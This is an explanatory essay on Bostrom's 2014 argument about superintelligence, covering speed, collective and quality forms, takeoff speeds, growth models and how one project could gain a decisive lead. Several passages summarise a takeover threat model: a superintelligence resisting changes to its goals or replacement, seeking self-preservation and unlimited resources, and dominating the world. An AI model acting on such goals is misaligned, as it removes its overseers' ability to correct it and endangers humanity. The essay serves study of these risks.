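# Speed, collective and quality superintelligence in the 2014 AI risk argument

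## The 2014 book and the terms of its argument

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* is about what would follow if people built machines more intelligent than themselves. Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford when the book came out in July 2014. In the preface he writes that such machines are somewhat likely to be built this century, but that his argument doesn't require a breakthrough to be close (p. vii). Most of the book concerns how quickly machines would move from human ability to something far beyond it, what power they would then have, and whether their makers could control how they used it.

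The preface opens by comparing humans with gorillas. Humans have no special strength or claws, yet the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, because humans have a modest advantage in general intelligence and have compounded it over generations. If machines gained a similar advantage over people, the fate of humanity would depend on the machines. Unlike gorillas, people get to build what might surpass them. But Bostrom thinks "we will only get one chance" (p. vii), because a superintelligence with the wrong goals would stop anyone from replacing it or changing those goals. The Oxford Martin School, the Oxford research centre that announced the book, described the practical question as whether people could engineer starting conditions that make the arrival of superintelligence survivable.

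He also warns that many of the book's points are probably wrong (p. viii). His conclusion is about a plausible default, meaning what could easily happen if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it.

### How chapters 3 to 8 fit together

The argument begins in chapter 3, where Bostrom describes three ways a mind could far exceed ours: it could be faster, be made of many minds, or be better at thinking. He also argues that machines have far more room to improve than brains do. In chapter 4 he says that once a machine reaches roughly human ability, he thinks it is more likely to pass far beyond that within years, or even hours, than over decades. In chapter 5 he argues that such a fast transition could put one project far enough ahead of all others to dominate the world if it chose to. In chapter 6 he explains how a system that starts as mere software might use skills such as strategic planning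 and technological research to turn intellectual ability into control of the physical world.

Chapter 7 turns from power to goals and rests on two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, intelligence and final goals are largely independent, so a very capable machine need not care about human welfare. Its only final goal might be to calculate the digits of pi. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, agents with very different final goals have reason to take many of the same intermediate steps, such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources.

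Bostrom combines these ideas at the start of chapter 8 (pp. 115–116). The first superintelligence may be able to shape the future, its goals could easily have nothing to do with human values, and it would probably have reason to gather resources without limit. Human bodies are made of usable matter, and people need many more resources to stay alive, so extinction could come quickly. He calls the outcome an existential catastrophe, a term that covers both the extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth and the permanent, drastic loss of its potential. He concedes that the reasoning leaves some points unresolved at this stage, and the later chapters are largely about ways of controlling what a superintelligence can do or wants to do.

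Bostrom introduces a large capability gap into the argument in chapters 4 to 6. The claims about goals in chapter 7 could be true of weak and powerful machines alike, and he remarks that they matter little for weak agents, which people can easily control (p. 115). An AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi is a nuisance if its owners can switch it off. So a reader could accept both theses about goals and still reject the conclusion by denying that any one system will get far enough ahead to be beyond control.

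### What counts as superintelligence

Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest (p. 22). Deep Fritz, a chess program of the time, beat people at chess but did not qualify because it could do nothing else. The definition does not depend on what the intellect runs on or whether it is conscious. In chapter 3 he rewords it slightly, comparing the intellect with the best current human minds across many very general domains, and admits that this is "still quite vague" (p. 52).

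In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) ruled out companies and the scientific community as superintelligences because, he argued, they are not intellects and do many things worse than a single brain. Nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community, for example. By 2014 he allowed that a system of many minds could count, though he set the threshold far above any existing organisation.

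The argument needs a scale as well as a definition, because exceeding one person's intelligence is different from exceeding humanity's. Bostrom provides this scale on pages 62 and 63 with a graph of the most advanced system's ability over time. The lower line, the human baseline, marks the effective ability of a representative adult with the information sources and technical aids available in developed countries. The upper line, the civilisation baseline, marks the combined intellectual ability of all humanity. A system whose intelligence vastly exceeds the civilisation baseline has reached strong superintelligence. On the way up, it may also pass the crossover, the point after which its improvement comes mainly from its own work rather than that of its human developers.

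A machine could therefore satisfy the definition of superintelligence while falling well short of the civilisation baseline. A single system much better than any living scientist in every field might still make fewer discoveries in a year than the world's millions of scientists combined, and it might be no match for the world's armies, companies and governments acting together. With strong superintelligence, humanity could no longer rely on its combined abilities exceeding the machine's.

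Both baselines stay fixed at the level of 2014, even if people become more capable afterwards. This makes the graph easier to draw, but by the time any machine reaches the civilisation baseline, the civilisation around it will have better tools than it had in 2014, probably including other advanced AI systems. A machine's lead over the humanity of 2014 therefore does not determine how it would fare against the humanity of its own time.

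### Takeoff and its three speeds

Takeoff is the passage from the human baseline to strong superintelligence. Bostrom separates how long it will last from when it will start. Someone could expect human-level machines to be a century away and still think that takeoff would then last only a few days. He sorts takeoffs by duration (pp. 63–65) because duration determines how much people could do to respond during one.

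| Takeoff | Duration | What people could do during it |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Minutes, hours or days | Fall back on whatever they had prepared beforehand |
| Moderate | Months or years | Apply existing institutions and security systems, with too little time to build new ones |
| Slow | Decades or centuries | Try approaches in sequence, train experts, negotiate and enforce treaties |

The boundaries between the categories are loose. A takeoff lasting weeks falls between fast and moderate, but Bostrom counts it as fast in chapter 5 (p. 78). A takeoff's speed also affects whether it could stay secret. News of a slow takeoff would get out, a small group might keep a moderate one secret, and a fast one could be over before outsiders noticed.

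Bostrom acknowledges that the historical record counts against his view. The nearest parallels, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, took decades to millennia, and a transition of comparable size has never happened within years or less (p. 65). He still thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is more likely than a slow one, which he does not rule out (p. 77). His reasons concern how machines improve, so they don't depend on the historical record.

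### Decisive strategic advantage and the two gaps

A project has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are sufficient for complete world domination (p. 78). The project might or might not use this advantage, but doing so could produce a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Bostrom uses the term abstractly, so a singleton could be a world democracy, a tyranny, one dominant AI, or even a set of global norms strong enough to enforce themselves (p. 83). Any of these could solve all major problems of global coordination. The United States, the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949, may have had a decisive military advantage within its reach, but it did not form a singleton (p. 87).

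Whether anyone gets a decisive strategic advantage depends on two gaps that are easy to confuse. The gap over humanity is how far an AI's abilities exceed the combined abilities of human civilisation. The gap over rivals is how far the leading AI project is ahead of the next best one. Chapter 4 is mainly about how an AI could open a gap over humanity, and chapter 5 about how a project could open one over its rivals.

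Either gap can be large while the other is small. Suppose two companies reach strong superintelligence in the same week. Their AIs far outclass unaided humans, but neither company can dominate the world, because that would require prevailing over every opponent, including those who have the second-best AI on their side. Bostrom discusses such futures, with several powers and no singleton, separately in chapter 11. Now suppose that one company is three years ahead of everyone else, but its best machine is about as able as a middling engineer. That lead is enormous by industry standards, but it gives the company no prospect of ruling anybody.

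The two gaps are also measured in different units. The gap over humanity is a difference in ability, while leads between projects are usually given as lengths of time, such as a few months or a few years. How much a lead in time is worth depends on how fast ability is growing. If two projects follow the same exponential curve, with ability doubling every D months, and the follower is L months behind, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable as the follower. A six-month lead makes the leader less than 4 per cent more capable if ability doubles every ten years, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. The particular numbers mean little, because intelligence has no agreed unit and Bostrom describes his own equation for its growth as merely qualitative (p. 65). The speed of takeoff matters so much to his argument because it can make the same modest lead trivial or overwhelming.

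### Where the ideas came from

The oldest of these ideas is runaway self-improvement. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Good compared the machine with individual people, and he did not ask in that passage whether a second such machine might appear soon after the first.

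Vinge (1993), a mathematician and science-fiction writer, quoted Good's definition in *Technological Singularity* but rejected the reassurance in its proviso. He thought such a machine would be no more a tool of humankind than humans are tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He also distinguished, as Good had not, between a faster mind and a better one. He argued that a person locked in a house by captors who thought a million times more slowly would have years of subjective time to plan an escape, and would surely find one. Vinge called this advantage "weak superhumanity". To show that there must be a stronger kind, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of its thinking would ever add up to a human insight. His "strong superhumanity" concerns what a mind can grasp. It differs from strong superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which concerns how far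 a system exceeds humanity as a whole.

The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated how far a leader could pull ahead of its rivals when they argued in late 2008 about whether an AI could improve itself very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, that uses its tools to improve its tools. It keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked why anyone who found that business plan absurd should believe the same story about a single AI or a small team of them, and he thought that information leaks would tend to hold any leader back. Yudkowsky put more weight on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement. He thought that this, along with early wins making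 later ones easier, explained how human brains had taken over the world.

In 2009, five years before *Superintelligence* was published, Nick Bostrom set out an early version of his view for Edge, a website that publishes short essays by scientists and philosophers. He described a machine that designs a smarter version of itself, which designs a smarter one still, until radical superintelligence arrives within weeks or hours. He left open whether the transition would be that abrupt or more gradual, with several powers taking part. Among the advantages of machines he listed processing speed, memory, and the ease of copying a mind with all its knowledge intact. He thought that better architectures and learning algorithms, which he called "qualitative" advantages, were harder to predict and might matter even more than speed and memory. He put the speed advantage of an artificial neuron over a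 biological one at a million to one, but gave no figure for the qualitative advantages.

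## Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

Vinge had already distinguished a faster mind from a better one. In chapter 3 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom keeps that distinction and adds a third possibility, a system made of many minds. He defines each form and argues that the three are equivalent in that a system of any one kind could eventually build the other two.

### Speed

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but faster by something like several orders of magnitude (p. 53). His simplest example is a whole brain emulation, a detailed computer simulation of a particular human brain, running on fast hardware. At 10,000 times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. These figures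 are about right. A four-hour afternoon at 10,000 times human speed equals four and a half years of work without sleep, and an eight-hour day at a million times human speed equals a little over 900 years.

The outside world would seem to such a mind to slow down by the same factor. Bostrom imagines a fast mind watching a friend's dropped teacup sink towards the carpet for several hours. (At 10,000 times human speed, a one-metre fall would actually seem to last about an hour and a quarter.) He therefore expects very fast minds to prefer digital objects and each other's company. Distance would also matter more to them. Light travels about a million times faster than a jet, so to a mind sped up a million-fold, sending a signal to the other side of the world would seem to take about as long as the flight does for a human passenger.

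Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, objects that fast calculators have existed for decades and nobody thinks them intelligent, but calculators don't meet Bostrom's definition because they cannot do everything a human intellect can do. Wilks makes a better objection when he imagines going through a phone directory with a superfast mind, computing statistics about the names while his hands turn the pages at their usual speed. Only the thinking gets faster. If a tenth of a project's time is spent waiting for physical events, even infinitely fast thought makes the whole project only ten times faster. Bostrom still puts a high value on speed alone. He told Andy Fitch, in the interview *Letter from Utopia*, that doing everything people can do, but much faster, would be enough to cause "a massive reshaping of the world".

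Whether speed also improves decisions depends on what else speeds up. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, the AI theorist Hutter (2012) considers a simulated society in which minds and surroundings accelerate together, and concludes that the inhabitants would notice nothing unless they could see outside. If only the mind accelerates, it can think for longer about each thing it observes, so it should decide better. But it receives less new information per hour of its own time, and Hutter suspects there is a limit to how much anyone can do with limited information.

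### Collective

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose overall performance, across many very general domains, vastly exceeds that of any existing cognitive system (p. 54). Bostrom finds this idea less clear-cut than speed superintelligence but more familiar, because companies, academic communities and humanity as a whole already solve problems that no member could solve alone. Such a system can improve by adding more or better members, or by organising them better.

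Bostrom sets a high threshold for collective superintelligence. Neither a 50 per cent increase in the world's population nor a better format for academic conferences would reach it. His example of a society that would is MegaEarth, a planet with our communication and coordination technology but a million times our population. If a scientist of Newton's or Einstein's rank arises once per 10 billion people, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them living at once, along with many more slightly lesser talents. Bostrom concludes that new ideas and technologies would appear there very quickly.

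Bostrom sets the threshold for collective superintelligence relative to the early twenty-first century. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago, and he remarks that on this basis alone present-day humanity is close to being a superintelligence by Pleistocene standards. He adds that a society with more collective intelligence need not be wiser or better off.

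MegaEarth depends on the assumption that 7 quadrillion people could make good use of tools that serve 7 billion. Its scientists, for example, would have roughly a million times as many papers to search through. Hutter grants that ant colonies and beehives seem more intelligent than single ants and bees, but he doesn't think it obvious how this scales, and he sees no clear link between the number of individuals involved in a decision and the intelligence of the result. Bostrom's argument would still work, however, if the rate of discovery grew much more slowly than the population. If a million times as many people made discoveries only a thousand times as fast, MegaEarth would do in a year what takes Earth a thousand years.

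### Quality

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter in a qualitative sense (p. 56). Bostrom admits that this notion is murky, because nobody has experience of minds above the human range. He approaches it through comparisons with minds below that range.

Bostrom first compares humans with other animals. Elephants and whales have larger brains than people do, so the amount of neural tissue alone cannot explain human abilities. Living in large societies cannot explain all of them either, because small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers have complex language and can plan ahead. Neither ants in huge colonies nor chimpanzees with intensive human training have comparable abilities. Bostrom therefore describes a quality superintelligence as at least as far above human intelligence as human intelligence is above that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees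 (p. 57). He acknowledges that technological civilisation also required a massive human advantage in collective intelligence, so the comparison supports the claim that minds differ in quality better than it shows how much one superior mind could achieve alone.

His other comparison is with people who lack one specific ability. Someone with congenital amusia cannot recognise or reproduce melodies, despite otherwise normal intelligence. So general intelligence does not guarantee every talent, and some talents require specialised circuitry. Bostrom infers that there may be talents no human has, and that a machine with no more computing power than a brain could gain enormously from having them.

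Hutter agrees that speed does not explain differences between species, since people are more intelligent than dogs without being faster. But he asks whether intelligence has an upper limit. In noughts and crosses, nobody can play better than a player who never loses. Chess also has a perfect strategy, though finding it by exhaustive search would take too much computation to be feasible. If human thinking were already close to the best possible on most real problems, better minds could differ from ours mainly in speed and in the information they had. Hutter doubts that people are so near the limit but says he cannot rule it out.

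Because "qualitatively smarter" is vague, other writers can also set a much lower bar. Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, propose keeping AI safe by giving it human limitations. They warn against allowing it more than ten gigabytes of storage, because it could then hold a copy of Wikipedia and be "qualitatively superintelligent" through direct access to all human knowledge. This would not meet Bostrom's standard, because a person with an encyclopedia to hand knows more than other people but does not surpass them in intelligence as humans surpass chimpanzees.

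### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom compares the three forms by what each could accomplish, directly or indirectly (p. 58). A system's direct reach is what it can do with its present abilities. Its indirect reach also includes what it could do after building something more capable.

The three forms differ in direct reach, but Bostrom doubts that they can be definitively ranked, because so much depends on how fast, large or smart a given system is. Other things being equal, speed helps most with tasks in which each of many steps depends on the last, such as a long calculation. A collective does best on work that people can divide into parts and check separately, or that needs many different skills. *Are corporations superintelligent*, an article on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a company that designs every part of a smartphone at once, though no number of employees could write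 an operating system in one minute.

Quality matters most for problems whose parts are too interdependent to solve or check piece by piece. Such problems might require concepts too complicated for a human mind to discover or use. Bostrom thinks some scientific breakthroughs, art and strategic planning may be of this kind, and he speculates that philosophy makes slow progress because human brains are badly suited to it. He doubts that an office building full of hack writers could have produced Proust's *In Search of Lost Time*. Similarly, *Are corporations superintelligent* suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity. MegaEarth partly avoids this problem, since a big enough population contains many Einsteins, but nobody in it is better than the best humans. For such reasons Bostrom calls quality superintelligence, "in some vague sense",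 the most capable form.

Bostrom argues that the three forms have equal indirect reach, because each could in time develop the technology to create the others. A fast emulation could spend subjective centuries designing better minds, for example. Wilks finds this odd. He sees no reason why a vastly faster intelligence should make leaps in quality, and he points out that past gains in processor speed did not by themselves make AI better. But Bostrom claims only that a fast mind could do the research that leads to a better one, and an emulation of a capable engineer can do research, which a fast processor alone cannot. He does have to assume that thinkers of human quality could eventually design something better than themselves. If they could not, extra speed would not get a fast mind to a better design, just as it would not help Vinge's accelerated dog reach human insight.

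Bostrom notes that humanity has the same indirect reach as the three forms if people can eventually build any kind of superintelligence. A machine's advantage in indirect reach must therefore come from time, and Bostrom adds that any of the three forms could create the others sooner than people could create the first. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) leaves out this question of time. It argues that any artificial general intelligence (AGI) could achieve all three forms, that AGI and superintelligence are therefore the same thing, and that a fast takeoff follows from the definitions. But the definitions don't establish how long achieving those forms would take, just as medieval Europeans' ability to build aircraft eventually didn't mean they were close to flying.

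### Why machines have more room to improve

Bostrom ends the chapter with ten advantages that digital minds could have over brains (pp. 59–61), a list that AI Impacts reproduces in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. The first five concern hardware and the last five software. He does not sort them by form of superintelligence, so the right-hand column below is an interpretation.

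| Advantage | Bostrom's reason | Form it mainly helps |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of components | Neurons peak at about 200 cycles a second, a microprocessor at about 2 billion | Speed |
| Internal communication | Nerve signals travel at up to 120 metres a second, optical signals at the speed of light | Speed and quality |
| Number of components | A skull limits a brain's size, while a computer can fill a warehouse | Quality and collective |
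| Storage | Human working memory holds four or five items | Quality |
| Reliability, lifespan and sensors | Processors do not tire, and a machine could have millions of sensors | All three |
| Editability | Programmers can change software and test the result easily | Quality |
| Duplicability | A copy starts with everything the original knew | Collective |
| Goal coordination | Identical copies could share one purpose | Collective |
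| Memory sharing | Copies could exchange what they have learned | Collective |
| New modules and algorithms | A mind could have dedicated machinery for engineering or business strategy | Quality |

A machine would not necessarily think ten million times faster than a person, even though its components are ten million times faster than the brain's. Trazzi and Yampolskiy point out that clock speed alone does not determine a processor's performance and that brains do far more in parallel than processors. But the brain cannot run through many steps in order quickly. Bostrom estimates that anything it does in under a second uses at most about a hundred sequential operations, and many useful algorithms are hard to break into parallel parts. He expects large gains from a mind that combines the brain's ability to recognise patterns with fast sequential processing.

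Faster internal signals would also allow a single mind to be much larger. For any two parts of a brain to exchange signals within ten milliseconds, the brain has to be smaller than about a tenth of a cubic metre. An electronic system could be the size of a dwarf planet and still meet the same condition. Larger working memory could let a mind grasp all at once relationships that people can only work through bit by bit.

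The software advantages seem most important for collectives, because they remove difficulties that every human organisation faces. A new employee takes decades to raise and educate, and may not want what the employer wants. Bostrom imagines a billion copies of one program that synchronise their databases regularly, so that every copy has whatever any copy learned in the previous hour. He notes that this requires standardised formats for memories, which the first brain emulations would not have. He also includes a shared goal in his definition of a "copy clan", a group of near-identical programs. The definition leaves open whether real copies would keep the same goal after working on different tasks.

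Bostrom argued that hardware could keep improving far beyond the limits of biological tissue. This does not show that a machine of 2014 was close to a human mind. He wrote then that the brain still compared favourably with digital computers in computational power, although the best supercomputers were already within the range of plausible estimates of the brain's power.

### Three forms and two baselines

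*Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critique of common assumptions about AGI, contrasts Bostrom with writers who treat intelligence as belonging only to individuals, because he also compares machines with humanity's combined intellectual ability. He makes that comparison in his civilisation baseline and for collective superintelligence. But he defines the speed and quality forms by comparison with one human mind, so the three definitions set very different standards.

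By definition, a collective superintelligence vastly outperforms every cognitive system that existed in 2014, including the largest, humanity itself. A speed superintelligence only has to be several orders of magnitude faster than one person, so how it compares with humanity as a whole is an open question. A rough calculation, which is not Bostrom's, gives a first idea of the answer.

An emulation at 10,000 times human speed does 10,000 person-years of work per calendar year. In 2021 the world had 1,352 researchers per million people, according to Medipol University's *Goal 9 • Industry, Innovation and Infrastructure*. With a world population of about 7.9 billion, that is roughly 10.7 million researchers. The statistics come from UNESCO, which counts researchers in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their working time on research count as one (Our World in Data, *Researchers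 in R&D per million people*, 2025).

The emulation therefore supplies slightly less than a thousandth of the world's annual research effort, so matching it would take about 1,070 emulations. A full-time researcher works about 1,800 hours a year. If the emulation worked around the clock, its contribution would rise nearly fivefold but remain under half of one per cent. At a million times human speed, its share would be about 9 per cent on ordinary working hours and a little under half around the clock.

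The count of researchers is uncertain. The World Bank's *Goal 9* warns that developing countries do not always count researchers who work in business, and statisticians fill gaps in the regional totals with estimates. The number has probably grown since 2021, because world spending on research, adjusted for inflation, rose by 4.7 per cent in 2022 and 4.2 per cent in 2023, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026). But even if the true figure were twice as high, the single fast mind would still be a small part of the total.

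A more serious problem is that person-years are not interchangeable. If a chain of reasoning takes one person fifty years, ten thousand people can't finish it in one year, but the emulation can finish it in less than two days. It also loses no time explaining its work to colleagues. But it has one person's training and blind spots, while 10,000 researchers have many specialities and can catch each other's mistakes. They also have laboratories, and faster thinking doesn't speed up experiments. Copying changes the comparison most, since anyone with enough hardware could run a thousand emulations, and the advantages of speed and numbers would multiply.

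Quality superintelligence cannot be expressed as a number of human researchers. If a problem needs an idea that no human can have, adding researchers never solves it, and one mind that can have the idea outperforms all of them on that problem. On ordinary problems, the same mind might match ten good scientists or ten thousand, and Bostrom's comparison with chimpanzees does not provide a number.

The calculation also shows an oddity in the definitions. Ten thousand people at normal speed supply as many person-years as the emulation, yet Bostrom would call the emulation a superintelligence and the 10,000 people an ordinary large organisation. His claim about indirect reach also becomes less obvious for a single fast mind. Suppose that designing a qualitatively better mind takes 200,000 person-years of thought. The emulation would need 20 years, or about ten weeks if it ran at a million times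 human speed. Humanity could provide the same amount of thought in a week if all its researchers worked on the problem and could divide it perfectly, but they could do neither. The fast mind's advantage then comes from how badly the work divides and how easily its owners could copy it, so the speed factor alone does not establish it.

### Whether the three are really distinct

Katja Grace, a researcher who led an online reading group on the book in 2014, suggested that collective intelligence is a means to speed or quality rather than a third kind of superintelligence. Her suggestion has some merit, because "speed" and "quality" describe how a system performs, while "collective" describes what it is made of. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* describes one mechanism that fits her suggestion well. A large group can often do cognitive tasks at a higher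 rate than one person, as a big accounting firm does with accounts. And if a group reaches conclusions that none of its members could reach, one could say it thinks better.

But a group is faster only at work that can be divided. A thousand accountants can finish a thousand sets of accounts in the time one accountant needs for a single set. In a long proof, each step has to wait for the one before it, and only a faster mind shortens that wait. The collective form is therefore still a useful category for asking which tasks a system could do, even if it is not a separate kind of intelligence. Bostrom also allows that a collective superintelligence could become a quality superintelligence. If the inhabitants of MegaEarth became closely enough integrated, he writes, they might eventually form one unified mind.

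Another doubt is whether quality reduces to speed. A person with enough paper and patience can execute any computer program by hand, including the program of a superintelligent machine. This suggests that a fast enough human mind could do whatever a better mind can. Hutter gives this some support by noting that many AI algorithms produce better results when they run longer, and that one theoretical agent, AIXI, would make optimal decisions in any environment if it had infinite computing power. He concludes that it is "non-trivial to draw a clear boundary between speed and intelligence".

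In practice the reduction fails because it is too slow. Trazzi and Yampolskiy cite Bostrom's estimate that the brain performs at most about 10^17 operations a second. A person carrying out one operation per second by hand would need about 3 billion years to reproduce a single second of a program running at that rate, and more than 3,000 years even with a million-fold speedup. Since Bostrom requires a quality superintelligence to be at least as fast as a human mind, this person would not qualify. They would also need to have the program already, and writing it is the hard part. Executing its steps would not give them any understanding of the ideas it produced.

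Trazzi and Yampolskiy observe that a machine with limited hardware could think at human speed and still be superintelligent in quality. Quality superintelligence is therefore the form whose existence is hardest to establish in advance, and the form that a limit on computing speed would do least to prevent.

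## Bostrom's case that one project could pull far ahead

A superintelligence's power depends on how far ahead it gets, whichever form it takes. In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers how fast a machine would improve after reaching human level. In chapter 5, he uses the result to argue that one project could gain a large lead over its competitors.

### Design effort and resistance

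Bostrom starts from an equation (p. 65):

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into improving a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to that effort. If years of skilled work make a system only slightly more intelligent, its recalcitrance is high. Katja Grace broke the argument into ten steps in *Superintelligence 6*, her reading group's 2014 post on the chapter, and marked the equation relating the two quantities as true by definition. The argument's substantive claims are therefore about how optimisation power and recalcitrance would change.

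Resistance can rise as work goes on, because people usually make the easiest improvements first, but it can also fall, because some improvements make others easier. In a jigsaw puzzle, the corners and edges go quickly, the middle is slow, and the last pieces are easy again because few places remain. Bostrom thinks resistance is high for most ways of raising intelligence without machines. Better diets help little where people already eat well, and enormous efforts to improve organisations raise humanity's total capacity by perhaps a couple of per cent a year (p. 67).

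Bostrom thinks resistance to improvement could be much lower once a machine has reached human level. The first brain emulation might require hundreds of scanning machines, but improving an existing emulation is mostly a software problem. Programmers could add neurons to one region and see what happened (p. 68). In other kinds of AI, a project might stay below human level for years because it lacks a single insight, and its system might jump far above that level as soon as the project finds it (p. 69).

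Progress might also look slower than it is. An AI's general reasoning could improve unnoticed while its specialised routines still gave better answers, then suddenly overtake them. Bostrom quotes Yudkowsky's suggestion that the gap between a "village idiot" and Einstein seems huge to humans but is tiny on a scale that includes mice and chimpanzees, so a machine might cross it in a month (p. 70).

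Even if better algorithms were hard to find, a machine could improve by learning more or by running on more computers. Bostrom imagines a system that reads with a ten-year-old's understanding but at a computer's speed. Within weeks it could master the contents of the Library of Congress and know more than any person (p. 71). A million dollars could buy thousands of times more hardware for a program that runs on a personal computer, though expanding one that already fills a supercomputer would cost more (p. 72). He calls such unused resources an overhang, because they are already available when the machine becomes able to use them.

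### Crossover

Design effort comes from the system itself, the project that runs it, and any outside work that helps it (p. 75). Bostrom expects the total to rise throughout a takeoff. At first people supply most of it, and a machine that shows spectacular promise attracts more money and researchers. After the crossover the system supplies most of the effort, so every gain in its ability also increases the effort going into the next gain.

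Few projects come close to this condition. *Superintelligence 6* gives the example of Google making its search engine 10 per cent faster. If Google's employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours on searches, they save 0.05 per cent of their time, and the company makes its next improvement 1.0005 times as fast. Google would approach crossover only if a 10 per cent improvement in its products made its staff nearly 10 per cent more productive.

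A participant in the same discussion accepted that a promising AI would attract more effort, but pointed out that many projects do so without ever supplying nearly as much of their own input as the rest of the world does. Bostrom doesn't estimate how much ability crossover would require, which is a serious omission because his strongest reason for expecting explosive growth applies only after crossover.

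### The two growth models in Box 4

Bostrom works through two simple models in a box on pages 75 to 77. He assumes that the system supplies design effort in proportion to its intelligence, I.

In the constant-resistance model, recalcitrance stays constant at k and all the effort comes from the system itself. Its intelligence, I, then grows at the rate dI/dt = I/k, so growth is exponential: I = Ae^(t/k), where A is the starting level. Intelligence doubles at equal intervals for as long as the model holds. Bostrom thinks each interval could be seconds long in some scenarios (p. 74).

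In the falling-resistance model, recalcitrance equals 1/I. Before crossover, people supply a constant effort c, so dI/dt = cI. Bostrom sets c so that the system doubles every 18 months, which he considers roughly in line with Moore's law, the long-run doubling of computing power per dollar, combined with progress in software. At crossover the system's effort equals c as well. From then on,

dI/dt = (c + I)I

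A recalcitrance of 1/I means only that constant effort produces a constant percentage gain. Going from 100 to 200 adds a hundred times as many units as going from 1 to 2. If both doublings take the same work, each unit in the later doubling takes a hundredth as much work.

If x is the system's intelligence as a multiple of its level at crossover, the time since crossover in months is

t = (18 / ln 2) × ln(2x / (1 + x))

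The first doubling after crossover therefore takes 7.5 months instead of 18. The next three take 4.7, 2.7 and 1.5 months, and the tenth takes about 18 hours. The system reaches a thousand times its crossover level after 17.9 months by Bostrom's figure, or 17.97 more exactly. At 18 months the equation gives an infinite value, though he notes that physical limits would take effect before then.

Bostrom calls the thousandfold result speed superintelligence, which fits because the model multiplies an existing ability and adds no new kind of thinking. But as the earlier estimate of research effort showed, a speed superintelligence need not surpass humanity as a whole. Strong superintelligence might also require many copies of the machine or better ways of thinking. Bostrom offers both models as illustrations and claims only that feedback after crossover strongly tends to make takeoff faster.

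### Two projects six months apart

Bostrom does not apply these models to competing projects. The following calculation applies them to two projects that follow identical curves six months apart and learn nothing from each other.

Under exponential growth with an 18-month doubling time, a leader six months ahead is always 2^(6/18), or about 1.26, times as capable as the follower. The falling-resistance model gives a very different result. The table shows each project's ability as a multiple of its level at crossover.

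| Months after the leader's crossover | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.26 times |
| 6 | 1.7 | 1 | 1.7 times |
| 12 | 3.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 times |
| 17 | 25 | 3.2 | 8 times |
| 17.97 | 1,000 | 3.8 | About 260 times |

Most of the gap opens in the last month. For most of the period, the lead would be modest, and an observer might expect it to stay that way. Near the end, even a one-month lead would make the leader about 40 times as capable as the follower. Copying would reduce these figures, perhaps by a lot, because the follower would not have to rediscover what worked for the leader.

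The final month is also the least realistic part of the model. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that growth can approach a vertical line only if the generation time, the time needed to go once around the feedback loop, shrinks towards zero. In Box 4, the generation time would have to be short enough for a machine to double its ability in about 18 hours, including any time for building and testing a successor. Ord also shows that growth can be faster than exponential without approaching a vertical line. If dI/dt = I log I, for example, growth is doubly exponential and I stays finite at every date.

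A limit on the generation time would shrink the gap but not remove it. Suppose neither project can grow faster than one doubling a month. The leader then takes about 22 months to reach a thousand times its crossover level. By then the follower has reached about 16 times that level, so the leader is still more than 60 times as capable. Ord himself expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind, which would make a winner-take-all outcome more likely.

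### Diffusion and past technology races

Bostrom starts his discussion of leads by noting that competitors learn from each other (p. 79). Followers can copy a leader's ideas, especially where intellectual property has weak protection. Governments can tax the leader, seize its assets or break it up.

He doubts that these pressures keep growing as the leader pulls away. A cyclist who stays close behind another rider is sheltered from the wind, but loses that shelter after falling too far back. Similarly, a project that falls far enough behind may no longer understand the leader's advances or have the technology to use them. An AI might also keep secrets better than a company, since its parts need not have interests of their own and it has no disgruntled employees for a rival to bribe. But Bostrom concedes in an endnote that an AI could be especially easy to steal, because it is software that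 fits on a portable memory device (p. 275).

Bostrom estimates how long leads usually last by comparing when the United States and the Soviet Union acquired six strategically important technologies (pp. 80–81). The lags between the two countries are approximate.

| Technology | First | Second | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 36 |
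| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 1 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 4 |
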